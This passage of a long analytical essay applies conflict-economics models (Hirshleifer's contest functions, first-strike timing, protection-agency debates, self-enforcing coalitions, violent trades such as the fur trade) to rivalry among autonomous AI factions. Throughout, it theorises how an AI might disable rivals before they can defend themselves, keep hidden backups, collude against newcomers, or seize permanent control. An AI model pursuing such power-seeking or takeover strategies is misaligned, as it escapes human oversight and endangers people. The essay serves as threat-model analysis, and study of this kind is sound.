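Here k measures how much each unit of the gap affects the odds of winning. If k is 0.04, a side with 120 units has a 69 percent chance of winning against 100, and a side with 1,020 has the same chance against 1,000. In the ratio form with m = 1, the second contest would be almost even. A side that makes no effort against 100 units has a 1.8 percent chance in the difference form but none in the ratio form.

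Whether peace is possible depends on what happens to a side that doesn't fight. Suppose each side chooses its effort to maximize its expected winnings minus that effort. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. Peace is never an equilibrium in the ratio form, because if both sides made no effort and split the prize, either could take all of it with the slightest effort. With a prize of 100 and m = 1, each side's equilibrium effort is 25 and its expected net gain is 25, while a peaceful split would give each side 50.

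In the difference form, the first unit of effort against a peaceful opponent raises the chance of winning by only k/4. In Hirshleifer's example, k = 0.04 and the prize is 100, so the first unit adds one percentage point. That gain is worth 1, the same as the effort it takes, and further units add less. Neither side gains by arming, so neither does, and each gets 50. A smaller prize would also leave them at peace. With a prize of 200, the first unit would be worth 2, and peace would break down.

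In a second example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends 65.8 on effort and the second doesn't resist. The first gets 93.3 percent of the prize, worth 307.4 to it after subtracting its effort, and the second gets 6.7 percent, worth 6.7. The second side could match the first side's effort, but it would be spending 65.8 for an even chance at 100. One-sided submission can't be an equilibrium in the ratio form, because the stronger side would cut its effort to almost nothing against an opponent that didn't resist, and resistance would then be worthwhile again.

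Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield where both sides are fully informed and weapons never lose their effect. The difference form fits better where the losers have refuges, information is poor, or the victor gets tired and distracted. Finding and seizing everything a loser owns takes a lot of effort even if the loser has stopped fighting, so a side that surrenders usually keeps something.

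A weaker AI faction might survive this way, by yielding most of what it had and keeping the rest. A fully peaceful outcome is less likely because of the size of the prize. Peace in the difference form requires a prize no greater than 4/k, and factions competing for permanent control of everything would be fighting over an enormous one. They would stay unarmed only if an extra unit of force barely changed the result.

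### When a balance lasts

Both examples describe a single contest, but rivals that survive one may fight again. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) asks when such a situation can last. Anarchy here means a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. A 2009 reprint gives examples including Chicago gangs during Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals.

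Each contestant in the model divides its resources between production and fighting. Anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and every contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy or to a formless state in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as with fish feeding in the open sea.

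A simplified version shows why decisiveness matters so much. Suppose two factions have resources R₁ and R₂, each puts the same fraction into fighting, and they then divide everything according to the ratio form. The ratio of their efforts equals the ratio of their resources, so after one round the new ratio is

R₁′/R₂′ = (R₁/R₂)^m.

Each round raises the ratio of the two factions' resources to the power m. If one faction starts with 1.2 times the other's resources, the ratio changes as follows.

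| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 342 |

The lead shrinks if m is below 1 and grows if m is above 1, much as n/t determined whether a market tips. If m is only slightly above 1, the lead grows slowly. The leader needs 34 rounds to get 99 percent of the total at m = 1.1, compared with five at m = 2. A contest that will end with one faction could therefore look like a stable balance for a long time.

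The threshold agrees with Hirshleifer's model on decisiveness. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, reports that the balance in that model breaks down abruptly when decisiveness is above 1 or incomes are too low. The simplified version leaves out incomes and each side's choice of how much to fight.

That choice can help the weaker side. In a similar model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, two equally productive rivals put the same *amount* into fighting even if one is richer. With resources of 120 and 100 and m = 0.5, each spends 36.7 on fighting and expects half of their combined output, so the gap closes in a single round. Hirshleifer called this tendency the *paradox of power*. A poorer side gains relatively more from seizing goods than from making them, so it devotes a larger share of its resources to fighting. But to match its rival's spending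 on fighting, it needs more than a fifth of the rival's resources when m is 0.5 and more than a third when m is 1.

The survival minimum also matters in this model. Two equal factions with 100 units each spend 33 on fighting if m is 0.5, and each ends up with 67. If m is 1, they spend 50 and end up with 50. If a faction needs 60 to maintain its hardware and power supply, the balance holds only in the first case, even though neither faction is stronger in either. An AI faction might survive on very little, since it could shut down most of its copies in hard times, and this would help several factions to survive.

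Hausken found that anarchy is more stable when the rivals are groups whose members would each prefer to leave the fighting to others. The balance can then last even if m is above 1, although as m rises, shocks upset it more easily and fewer groups can coexist. Human armies and gangs have this free-rider problem. If Dai is right that copies of one AI would mostly avoid it, their factions would resemble the contestants in Hirshleifer's model, each of which acts as a single agent. A balance among them would be more fragile than one among human groups with the same weapons.

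Patience might not help either. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a war can change the rivals' positions for years afterward, so a party that cares about the future may prefer fighting to a series of short truces. Suppose two equal factions together produce 100 units a year and spend 20 on guarding against each other, leaving 40 each. A war would reduce the total to 70 that year, but the winner would then have all 100 every year because it would have nobody to guard against. Each faction's expected income would be 5 lower in the year of the war and 10 higher in every later year. A faction that cared mostly about avoiding total loss would refuse this gamble, but one that valued resources in proportion to their amount would take it.

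In *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, Dowd (1997) accepts Hirshleifer's analysis of violent anarchy but objects that anarchy need not be violent. Rivals lose resources by fighting, so they have reason to agree on rules or go to arbitration. As punishment, they can refuse to deal with anyone who ignores a ruling. Medieval merchants ran their own courts on this basis. When a fish wholesaler sold herring that turned out to be mixed with sticklebacks and rotten fish, he covered the loss because other merchants would otherwise have stopped trading with him.

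This is a good answer to the claim that order always requires a state, but it works best for people who need to keep trading and can't profitably seize each other's goods. Dowd concedes that such mild penalties would hardly have restrained the gunslingers of the American West, though he argues that private institutions kept order there too. Among AI factions, arbitration would be most promising where each depended on the others for something it couldn't take, such as the practical knowledge needed for one step of chip production.

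### The first strike

Hirshleifer's models account for effort but give neither side a head start. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make timing the main issue. They assume that the first AI able to disable all potential rivals would want to do so before they could interfere with its plans. A later AI would want to prepare a defence. The result depends on which is ready first.

Let T be the time that either AI takes to become free to act and capable of planning an attack or a defence. The leader can strike at time T + attack time. The follower starts later by some lag, so its defence is ready at lag + T + defence time. T appears on both sides and cancels out. One AI therefore prevails if

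attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 5, the leader wins when the follower is more than 15 days behind, even if the follower works just as fast. If attack and defence take equally long, the follower loses with any lag.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to use the model when nobody knows these times. In their first example, a person expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence about twice as fast as attack. This person gives a 90 percent probability to the lag being the longest of the three times and 2 percent to defence being the longest. The leader wins in both cases, so the probability of a single winner is at least 92 percent. It could be higher, because the leader can also win when attack takes longest, if the lag and defence times add up to more than the attack time.

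They also treat the three times as bell curves. With an average lag of 60, an average attack time of 6 and an average defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, the probability of a single winner is about 0.3 percent. The following results use the figures from this second case and change only the average lag.

| Average lag | Probability of a single winner |
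|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 25 | 32% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 35 | 97% |

The probabilities are illustrations and can be no better than the estimates behind them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it likely that both the lag and the defence time would exceed the attack time, which would favour a single winner.

AI developers have tended to match each competitor's new system within months, and a lead that short is worth little in a market. But in the model of a contest of force, a six-month lead is decisive if an attack takes one month. Defenders could make up for the lag by starting to protect their systems earlier. If the lag is 180 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 10, they would have to start at least 160 days before the follower was ready to begin a defence on its own.

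### Relaxing the assumptions

The simplest version of the model has two AIs with fixed roles. The leader must attack and the follower must defend. Changing each of these assumptions affects the result differently.

| Assumption | Effect of relaxing it |
|---|---|
| The leader always attacks and the follower always defends | Small, unless a failed attack brings a heavy penalty |
| Only the leader can attack | Small, because a follower that prepares an attack risks being hit first |
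| Each AI knows whether it is ahead | Both become more cautious, which favours several survivors |
| There are only two AIs | More rivals make attacking less attractive and defending more attractive |
| The AIs don't bargain | Large gains from trade could give the leader reason to keep a deal |
| Timing alone decides who wins | A contest success function could give each side a chance |

The penalty for failure is the most important of these. Suppose the leader values victory at 100 and leaving its rival alone at 60. If a failed attack is worth 50, the leader attacks when its chance of success is above 20 percent. If failure is worth 0, it needs more than 60 percent, and if failure is worth −300, more than 90 percent. A leader that would lose nothing by failing would attack on any chance of success. Retaliation and lost trade could both make failure worse, which would help keep the peace.

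Additional rivals make a complete victory harder because the leader has to beat every one of them. A leader with a 90 percent chance against each of four rivals has a 66 percent chance of beating them all, if the outcomes are independent. But rivals that ran the same software could all be defeated by one attack, so assuming independence would overstate the chance that at least one survives.

*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. It uses Hirshleifer's difference form to model how families or social groups accumulate power over generations. In the model, closely matched rivals spur each other on, while those far behind give up. Equality can last among a few rivals, but it breaks down as their number grows, and then only dictatorships or narrow oligarchies are stable.

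The formula partly explains this. For a side whose chance of winning is p, the value of another unit of power is proportional to p(1 − p). This is greatest at p = ½, where two equal rivals already are. Ten equal rivals each have p = 0.1, so p(1 − p) is 0.09. If one of them gets ahead and reaches p = 0.2, p(1 − p) rises to 0.16, giving it more reason than before to keep building power. The two models are compatible because they describe different dangers. More factions would make a sudden takeover harder but could make gradual consolidation more likely.

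Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that bargaining would prevent an attack. They rely on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may fight if they have reason to lie about their strength or can't credibly promise to keep an agreement. A follower that gave up resources to the leader couldn't be sure of being left alone, since the leader would still gain by attacking and would now be relatively stronger.

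The assumption that a completed defence stops every later attack deserves more doubt, because a defence that works this year might fail against next year's better methods. A faction that survived the first strike would then still face the repeated contest, where decisiveness determines what happens to the leader's advantage.

### What could set decisiveness among AIs

Decisiveness is different from an advantage for attack or defence, though the two are easily confused. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the ratio form in which one side is favoured even when both are equally armed. Suppose a defender wins 75 percent of contests against an equal force. To have an even chance, an attacker needs nine times the defender's strength if the decisiveness parameter m is 0.5, three times if m is 1, and only 1.7 times if m is 2. High decisiveness can therefore cancel much of the protection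 of a good defensive position.

Cyberattacks could be highly decisive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that attackers have the advantage when both sides have searched little for flaws in the defender's software, because the two sides are unlikely to have found the same ones. Defence improves once the defender can find and fix nearly every flaw. Suppose, for example, that a system has 100 flaws, both sides find each flaw with the same probability, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has found at least one that the defender missed.

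| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

More capable AI would help both sides search for flaws, and the table suggests that this favours defence only when the search is close to complete. The studies of cyber conflict that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite date from 2005 to 2019, before AI systems could do much of the searching, so they are weak evidence of whether attack or defence would have the advantage. Defenders may also be able to prove that a program contains no flaws of a certain kind, in which case no attacker could find one. But factions would keep writing new software, which could contain new flaws.

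The result of an attack also depends on how similar the target's machines are. Machines that run the same program share its flaws, so a faction made of identical copies on identical hardware might lose everything at once. A faction that used several different designs would give up some efficiency, but it would be more likely to lose only some of its machines, which would make conflicts less decisive.

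Hidden backups work like the refuges in Hirshleifer's difference form, since they let a defeated faction keep something. If the victor has a 95 percent chance of finding each backup, it has a 36 percent chance of finding all of 20, and less than 1 percent of finding all of 100. But a stored copy needs a computer to run on, so backups lower decisiveness only if the victor can't control every large computer. Backups could also encourage attacks, because a faction that knew it would survive a defeat would have less to fear from starting a war it might lose.

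The threat of mutual destruction has a different effect. It doesn't make the stronger side less likely to win, but it reduces what there is to gain. In the earlier example of a truce between two equal factions, attacking was better only if p(1 − d) was more than ½. For a faction that already holds a share s, the condition becomes

p(1 − d) > s,

where p is again its chance of winning and d is the fraction of everything that the war destroys. Two equal factions therefore have no reason to fight once a war would destroy half of the total, even if the attacker is sure to win. A leader with 90 percent has so little left to gain that a threat to destroy a tenth of the total would deter it. A weak faction could therefore protect itself without matching the leader's strength, provided it could still do that much damage after a surprise attack.

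This protection is weaker if the leader expects the other faction to grow. A leader with 90 percent today might attack to avoid having only 60 percent later. The protection is also weaker against superorganisms like those Shulman describes, which can replace lost copies. And a faction about to be destroyed may gain nothing by retaliating, so its threat to do so might not be believable. It could make retaliation automatic, but then a false alarm might start a war.

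## Coalitions and protection agencies without a state above them

With more than two rivals, the outcome of a contest depends on their alliances as well as their individual strength. Economists and philosophers have discussed this for decades in debates over *anarcho-capitalism*, the proposal that private companies should replace the state's police, courts and laws. Critics argue that companies selling force would end up as a monopoly, which would just be a new state. These debates are useful here because the participants treat force as an industry.

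### Nozick's dominant agency

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case for monopoly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people without a government who pay *protective agencies* to defend them and judge their disputes. Several agencies start out in the same area. Sooner or later, a client of one accuses a client of another, the agencies disagree about who is right, and one tries to punish a person whom the other has promised to defend. Nozick considered three outcomes:

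- One agency always wins such battles, and the loser's clients move to the winner.
- Each agency wins near its own centre of power, and people move house or change agency until every territory has only one.
- The agencies are evenly matched, and to avoid endless fighting they agree to obey a common court of appeal.

Nozick argued that this tendency arises because the value of protection depends on how strong an agency is compared with its rivals. Suppose that disputes arise between random pairs of people and the larger agency always wins. If it has 60 percent of all clients, a client of the smaller agency has effective protection in only 40 percent of disputes. If the larger agency grows to 80 percent, that figure falls to 20 percent, while the larger agency's clients are as safe as before. Each client who leaves the smaller agency makes it worse for those who stay, which Nozick called a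 "declining spiral". Telephone networks can tip toward one company in a similar way, but without the companies physically fighting each other.

In the third outcome, several agencies survive under a shared court. Nozick still counted this as close to a state because everybody in the area lives under one legal system. Among AI factions, the same arrangement would be multipolar as long as each faction could stop obeying the court. His argument therefore supports a prediction of common rules more strongly than a prediction that one agency will absorb the rest.

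The spiral also depends on clients being able to leave. A defeated faction's own copies and machines would not switch to a stronger protector, so the faction would lose only what the enemy destroyed or captured. But the spiral would apply to companies, governments or minor AI systems that relied on a faction for protection.

Territory is another difficulty. *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* objects that Nozick assumes boundaries, although clients and non-clients could come into conflict over any distance. A cyberattack is about as effective on the other side of the world as next door, so factions that fought mainly over networks might not be stronger in any particular region. But data centres and power plants have physical locations, and seizing them takes force that weakens with distance. Regional strongholds are therefore more plausible if factions have to fight physically.

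Nozick also discussed "outlaw" agencies, which attack people without any claim of justice. He expected them to have a harder time than states, because people obey a state partly out of a sense of duty but would see themselves as an outlaw agency's victims. This restrains a faction that needs human workers or soldiers, but the restraint would weaken as the faction automated their jobs.

### Friedman's ten thousand agencies

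The economist David Friedman takes a more hopeful view in *The Machinery of Freedom* (second edition, 1989). In his main example, a man's television disappears, and a camera identifies the thief. The owner's agency plans to send six men to collect the set, but the suspect's agency has a contract to defend him. If they fight, both agencies may have to pay their employees more for the danger and raise their prices. A third agency will then take their customers, so the managers let an arbitrator decide. Experienced agencies would choose their arbitrators in advance.

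Protection agencies would also bargain over the law. Suppose a court that allows capital punishment is worth $20,000 a year to one agency's clients, and a court that forbids it is worth $40,000 a year to another's. The second agency can pay the first $30,000 a year to accept a court that forbids it, leaving each side $10,000 better off. AI factions with different goals could trade the same way, each giving up the rules it cares about least.

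Friedman responds to the objection that the strongest agency would win every dispute by arguing that battles are expensive and dangerous for the clients who live where they are fought. Those clients would switch to a more peaceful agency, and the warlike one would be unable to pay its troops. He expects an agency for criminals to fail too, because stolen goods are worth less to the thief than to the victim, so victims would outspend thieves.

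Friedman takes the danger of collusion more seriously. He grants that if only two or three agencies covered the whole United States, they might conspire to set themselves up as a government. If there were 10,000, the customers of any group that tried this could hire someone else to protect them. He guesses that the number would be closer to 10,000 than to 3, because police forces that serve a million people seem far larger than the most efficient size.

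A post on Econlib, an economics website, reports that a student responded to this guess by asking why states have emerged and lasted for thousands of years if economies of scale in protection are so weak. Part of the answer may be that the efficient size of a force is different for catching burglars than for winning battles. A force of a hundred officers can patrol a town very well and still lose to an army.

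Most of Friedman's reassurance doesn't apply to AI factions. Fighting would be expensive for them too, but a faction with its own power supply and weapons doesn't need subscribers' fees to keep fighting. The high cost of chips and research also makes a few factions more likely than thousands, and Friedman thought that agencies might conspire if there were only a few of them.

### Cowen's network

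The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that if agencies could cooperate to keep the peace among themselves, as Friedman's argument required, they could also form a cartel. Friedman responded in *Law as a Private Good* (1994), and Cowen restated his argument in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*.

Cowen describes protection as a *network industry*, in which competitors have to cooperate to sell their product. Nobody wants a protection agency whose rulings the other agencies ignore, so each agency needs good relations with the rest. Supermarkets, by contrast, can fight price wars with each other without putting off shoppers.

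An ordinary cartel fails when members secretly undercut it or when new firms enter. A network of protection agencies could prevent both by refusing to arbitrate with any agency that broke the cartel's rules or was not a member. It could then divide the country into exclusive territories and collect taxes.

Cowen and Friedman both expect outlaw agencies to fail, but for different reasons. Friedman expects their customers to leave. Cowen points out that customers might prefer an agency that promised never to hand over a guilty client. Such an agency would fail only because the other agencies fought it or refused to deal with it, and they could do the same to an honest newcomer that charged less.

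Cowen also doubted that having many agencies would help. He argued that today's many police forces and local governments already act together, and that what matters is how many bodies can give a final ruling. Agencies too numerous to organize a cartel would also be too numerous to organize the punishment of outlaws. Cowen described his conclusion as "guarded pessimism", after Friedman had described his own as "guarded optimism".

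Factions would face this problem if they set up a common body to settle disputes or verify limits on weapons. That body would need to find hidden data centres and coordinate action against their owners. Its inspectors could also find a new faction while it was still small, and the members might destroy it and describe this as a safety measure. Because a newcomer could in fact be dangerous, outsiders would find it hard to tell enforcement from collusion.

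### Agreements that enforce themselves

Bryan Caplan proposed a solution to Cowen's dilemma in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993) by distinguishing two kinds of boycott. Nobody has to force a firm to avoid a known thief, because dealing with thieves is bad for business. But a firm that boycotts a company only because its prices are low gives up a profitable deal for the benefit of the whole industry.

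Suppose there are ten agencies, and keeping a newcomer out of the market is worth 30 to them in total, or 3 each. Suppose also that an agency that refuses to arbitrate with the newcomer loses 10 in the resulting fights. Each agency will then make a private deal with the newcomer and hope that the others refuse. If the newcomer were a gang that cheated everyone it dealt with, each agency would avoid it without being asked.

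In *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, Caplan and Stringham (2003) reply to Cowen by distinguishing self-enforcing from non-self-enforcing interaction. They argue that an agency arbitrates because fighting would leave it worse off, but stays in a cartel only if someone punishes it for leaving. They support this with case studies of how networks behaved before and after antitrust law.

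Caplan had also argued that networks differ in strength. A bank can't issue a widely accepted credit card without a network such as Visa, so expulsion is a serious threat, but a professor can leave an economists' association and keep working. Caplan expected protection to be a weak network because most crime is local, each case is different, and agencies also sell patrols and guards, which they can provide without partners. He pictured some ten to thirty networks linked by two-party contracts.

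Several of these conditions would differ for AI factions. Their disputes would probably be worldwide, which favours a stronger network, but six factions form only 15 pairs and could manage without a central body. The small number also undermines the main argument about boycotts. In the example, two agencies would each gain 15 by keeping the newcomer out and lose only 10 by refusing, so each would refuse in its own interest, without a cartel to force it.

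### The reply to Caplan and Stringham

Cowen and Sutter (2005) conceded in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* that collusion requires more organization than arbitration, but argued that the difference is small because arbitration also requires a great deal of organization.

They start with a confrontation between two agencies. Suppose the claim in dispute is worth 10 and a fight costs each agency 30. If one agency presses the claim and the other gives way, the first gains 10 and the second gains nothing. If both press it and each has an even chance of winning, each expects 5 − 30 = −25. An agency therefore does best to give way to an opponent that won't, and to press its claim against one that will. Both outcomes in which one agency gives way are stable, regardless of which agency is in the right.

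An agency that expects a hundred such disputes has up to 1,000 to gain by becoming the one that never yields. It may therefore accept a loss of 30 in each of several early fights. The agency that keeps yielding loses its clients, and the market becomes more concentrated.

A neutral arbitrator could decide which agency yields in each case. But somebody has to choose the arbitrators, replace those who retire, admit new agencies and expel members that ignore rulings. A body that can do all this can also tell its members not to arbitrate with a newcomer. Members would have several reasons to comply:

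- Expulsion would cost them the benefits of the network.
- The network can watch the arbitrators, which is easier than detecting secret price cuts.
- An agency that backs down to a newcomer may lose its own clients to members that stand firm.
- Other members may help it in a fight.

The network's arbitrators could avoid a war by awarding the newcomer just enough to prevent one, but not enough for it to serve its clients well. If a two-thirds vote can expel a member, two-thirds of the members could also make the rest change their laws. Cowen and Sutter thought that price fixing would be harder at first, but that a core group of agencies might eventually impose taxes, after which undercutting would no longer matter.

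Their clearest example is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. In 1952 it approved measures to punish colleges that paid their players, and it later held players' pay far below the revenue they generated. A rival association existed but didn't prevent this. Their other example is the medieval merchant guild, which organized boycotts of cities whose rulers had seized traders' goods. These boycotts were hard to maintain because the fewer merchants came to a city, the more its ruler valued each one and the safer each merchant would be there. The guilds threatened to expel members who broke a boycott, and many later used that power to keep out competitors.

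These cases are good evidence that a body set up to keep order can become a cartel, but weaker evidence that it will become a government, since neither organization took over by force. For a handful of AI factions, Cowen and Sutter have the better argument about newcomers. Caplan and Stringham's distinction still helps us decide which agreements to trust. Two factions that would both lose badly from a war can keep a truce on their own, but an agreement to tolerate a weak third faction needs some other support.

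### Hanson's compromise

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), Robin Hanson partly agreed with both sides. He thought outlaw agencies would probably lose customers even without much coordination against them, and that the network effects might well be weak. But he also thought collusion would be so profitable for the agencies, and so harmful to everyone else, that even a small chance of it would put most people off a fully private system. He therefore proposed leaving police, courts and the choice of law to private companies while a central government enforced antitrust rules and defended the country.

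One worry is that such a government would expand beyond its two tasks. Hanson replied that public opinion at least roughly limits what governments do, and could confine this one to those tasks if people saw no others as legitimate.

The proposal would work for AI factions only if some enforcer could defeat any coalition of them. Human governments might fill that role while they still controlled most of the world's weapons and data centres. If an AI filled it, the outcome would already be unipolar in the sense that matters most, because an enforcer strong enough to break up every coalition could also take everything the factions owned. Public opinion would restrain that AI only if it cared what people thought or depended on them to operate.

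### Coalitions that hold themselves together

Without clients, courts and customers, the problem reduces to which group of armed rivals can stay together if any of them can gang up on the others. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), which is about dictatorships and juntas, where no court makes allies keep their promises. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), Egorov and Sonin still list palace coups and the collapse of a ruler's support coalition among the main internal threats to such regimes.

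In the simplest version of the model, each rival has a fixed amount of power. A group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else, and the survivors divide all resources in proportion to their power. Each rival wants above all to survive, and then to get as large a share as possible. A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no smaller group within it both holds more than half of the coalition's power and would be self-enforcing after expelling the rest.

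The definition refers to itself, but it can be applied starting with the smallest groups. A single rival is always self-enforcing because nobody is left to expel it. Two rivals of unequal power are not self-enforcing, because the stronger has more than half of their combined power and can eliminate the weaker.

Suppose three rivals have powers of 3, 4 and 5. None has more than half of the total of 12, so none can win alone. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. For example, if 4 and 5 expelled 3, then 5 would eliminate 4. The weaker partner in any alliance would therefore refuse to join, so all three survive.

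If a fourth rival with a power of 10 joins, it is twice as strong as any other, but the original three have 12 between them and can eliminate it. They can do so safely because they will still be a stable trio afterward. The new rival can't save itself by offering one or two of them an alliance, because it is stronger than any two of them combined and could then eliminate whoever accepted.

Small changes in the numbers can produce quite different results:

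| Powers | Survivors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 5 | The stronger eliminates the weaker |
| 3, 4, 5 | All three | The weaker member of any pair would be next |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | Together they outweigh 10 and remain stable |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3 and 4 | They outweigh 5, and each gets a larger share without it |
| 2, 3, 6, 10 | All four | Without 10, the rival with 6 would dominate the others |
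| 2, 49, 50 | All three | The weakest can tip the balance between the other two |

The last row shows that a third party may need little power. Three unequal rivals are stable as long as the weakest has more power than the gap between the other two. A faction with 2 percent of the world's power could therefore survive beside two much larger factions, and keep them from fighting, if their shares differed by less than 2 percentage points. If the stronger one pulled further ahead, that protection would disappear.

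Strength can also be a disadvantage. In the fourth row, a newcomer with a power of 2 joins the stable trio of 3, 4 and 5. The strongest member is then excluded, because 3 and 4 can get larger shares by partnering with the newcomer instead. A leading faction would therefore have good reason to prevent even a minor newcomer from appearing.

When rivals are nearly but not exactly equal, only certain numbers of them are stable, such as 1, 3, 7 and 15, where each is double the previous number, plus one. Five rivals shrink to three because three of them form a majority and can trust each other afterward. Seven survive because a stable group of three is too small to defeat the other four, while any group of four, five or six would later shrink to three. A plan to keep the world multipolar by maximizing the number of factions could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to economies of scale.

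### How this differs from a market

No market force protects the weakest competitor in this way. In Cournot's model, the surviving firms gain when a competitor closes, and even a weak firm is better off with one rival than with two. Armed factions, by contrast, could prefer to keep a third party even if they disliked it and wanted nothing it produced.

Mergers stall in the Cournot model because the firm outside the merger gets most of the benefit, whereas plots in the coalition model stall because one of the plotters would lose everything. A large enough cost saving can make a merger worthwhile, but no share of the spoils can compensate a faction that expects to be eliminated next, so the second obstacle is stronger while it lasts.

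But this protection depends on the plotters being unable to make binding promises. If 4 and 5 could commit never to attack each other, they could expel 3 and share everything. Writers on AI often hope that AI systems will be better than people at proving what they will do, perhaps by showing each other their code. If there are three factions, that ability could let two of them eliminate the third.

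Combining goals in a jointly built successor would have the same effect. If the factions with powers of 3 and 4 merged, their successor would have a power of 7 against 5, and neither faction would have to fear expulsion. In the model, factions therefore have a reason to merge that firms do not have.

The threat of a destructive war can also encourage consolidation. Suppose 4 and 5 have already expelled 3, so 5 holds 5/9 of the total. It has no reason to attack 4 if the war would destroy more than 4/9 of the total. In that case, 4 no longer needs a third party for protection. Expelling 3 raises both survivors' shares by a third, so it is worthwhile if it destroys less than a quarter of the total. Two factions that could devastate each other but easily crush a third would therefore expel it, even though all three survive in the version of the model where fighting destroys nothing.

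Letting victors capture a defeated rival's machines could also weaken the trio. In the basic model, the rival's power disappears. If the victors could seize it, 4 might take two units from the defeated faction and 5 might take one, leaving them with 6 each. Neither would then have a majority over the other. A single new data centre would break the tie, but the two might accept that risk if they thought they could keep their growth equal.

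The assumption that a majority always wins makes the contest very decisive, since even a slight advantage in strength guarantees victory. If luck gave the weaker side a real chance, the stronger of two survivors might not attack the weaker, and the weaker would again have less to fear from betraying the third.

### Mistakes, accidents and growth

The trio also relies on its members knowing how strong they are and thinking ahead. If the member with power 4 wrongly believed its power was 6, it might join the member with power 5 in expelling the member with power 3, because each would expect to win the final contest. This mistake would be more likely if factions hid their hardware for safety.

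Roman history offers two partial parallels. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus dominated Roman politics together until Crassus died in 53 BC, and within four years the other two were at war. In the next generation, Octavian, Antony and Lepidus shared power. Octavian took over Lepidus's army in 36 BC and defeated Antony five years later. The first parallel fits the model well. In the second, Antony had a strong reason to protect Lepidus but was campaigning in the east and did not intervene. Capable AI systems would probably be better at foreseeing who would be eliminated next, though they could still be too busy or too far away to act.

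Unequal growth is a slower threat. If three factions had power 3, 4 and 5, and the strongest grew 3 percent a year relative to the others, it would have more power than both of them combined after 12 years. The other two could destroy it before then, but the weakest would still be left alone with a stronger rival. Either way the weakest faction loses, and it can gain time only by helping to slow the leader down without destroying it.

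An accident could end a balance based on fear much sooner, even if the balance looks secure. In the earlier example of random failures without entry, five factions took 64 years on average to be reduced to one. In the coalition model, five nearly equal factions are first reduced to three. The next failure leaves an unstable pair, and the stronger faction then eliminates the weaker. With the same 2 percent annual risk for each faction, the first failure among the three comes after about 17 years on average.

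The weaker survivor's best hope would be to find a new third party quickly. If the two survivors had powers of 4 and 5, any newcomer with a power of more than 1 would restore the balance. The weaker faction would have reason to give away some of its own hardware to create such a newcomer, provided the newcomer had its own goals and the stronger faction did not attack first.

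## Evidence from businesses that used violence

Nobody has measured how decisive a conflict between AI factions would be, or how well a truce between them would hold. The closest evidence comes from industries where competitors sold to customers but could also raid, kidnap or kill each other. Economists and historians have studied several of these industries, and only some ended up with one dominant organization.

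| Trade | Rivals at the start | Rivals later | What the state did | How long the result lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furs, northern North America | Two large companies | One, after a merger in 1821 | Extended the merged company's legal monopoly | Until the late 1840s |
| Illegal gambling and loans, New York | Many small businesses | Still many in the mid-1970s | Banned and policed the trades | No monopoly formed |
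| Drugs, São Paulo | Many local gangs in the 1990s | One wholesaler and many retailers | Fought the winner in 2006 and 2012, but mostly tolerated it in between | At least 2003 to 2012 |
| Neighbourhood gangs, Medellín | Many | More than 350, with larger groups above them | Greatly expanded the police | Still in place around 2020 |
| Drug trafficking, Mexico | Six major organizations in 2006 | Several, often fighting over the same places | Cracked down on traffickers | No stable result |

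### The fur trade

A royal charter gave the Hudson's Bay Company the sole right to trade in the lands draining into Hudson Bay in 1670, but in practice it had competitors. The strongest was the North West Company, which Scottish traders in Montreal had formed by 1779 and which had absorbed another rival by 1804.

For years the two companies rarely attacked each other, though they could have done so from the start. According to the University of Oxford's *The Hudson's Bay Company* (2019), the company's London committee told its officers in 1806 to "maintain the utmost peace and harmony" with their opponents. Carlos (1981), in *The Causes and Origins of the North American Fur Trade Rivalry*, traces the end of this restraint to a financial crisis in 1809–10. The Napoleonic Wars had closed much of Europe to British furs, and the Hudson's Bay Company responded by competing aggressively, expanding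 its trade and backing settlements that cut across the other company's routes.

In 1816, 21 Hudson's Bay Company employees and one Métis man (of mixed European and indigenous ancestry) died in a fight at Seven Oaks, in what is now Winnipeg. By then, traders from both the Hudson's Bay Company and the North West Company were using hired toughs and kidnapping. Lord Selkirk, who had founded a colony in the area, captured the North West Company's post at Fort William, and the company lost two years' trade as a result. The fur trade fits Hirshleifer's survival condition fairly well, since years of peace ended when one company ran short of money.

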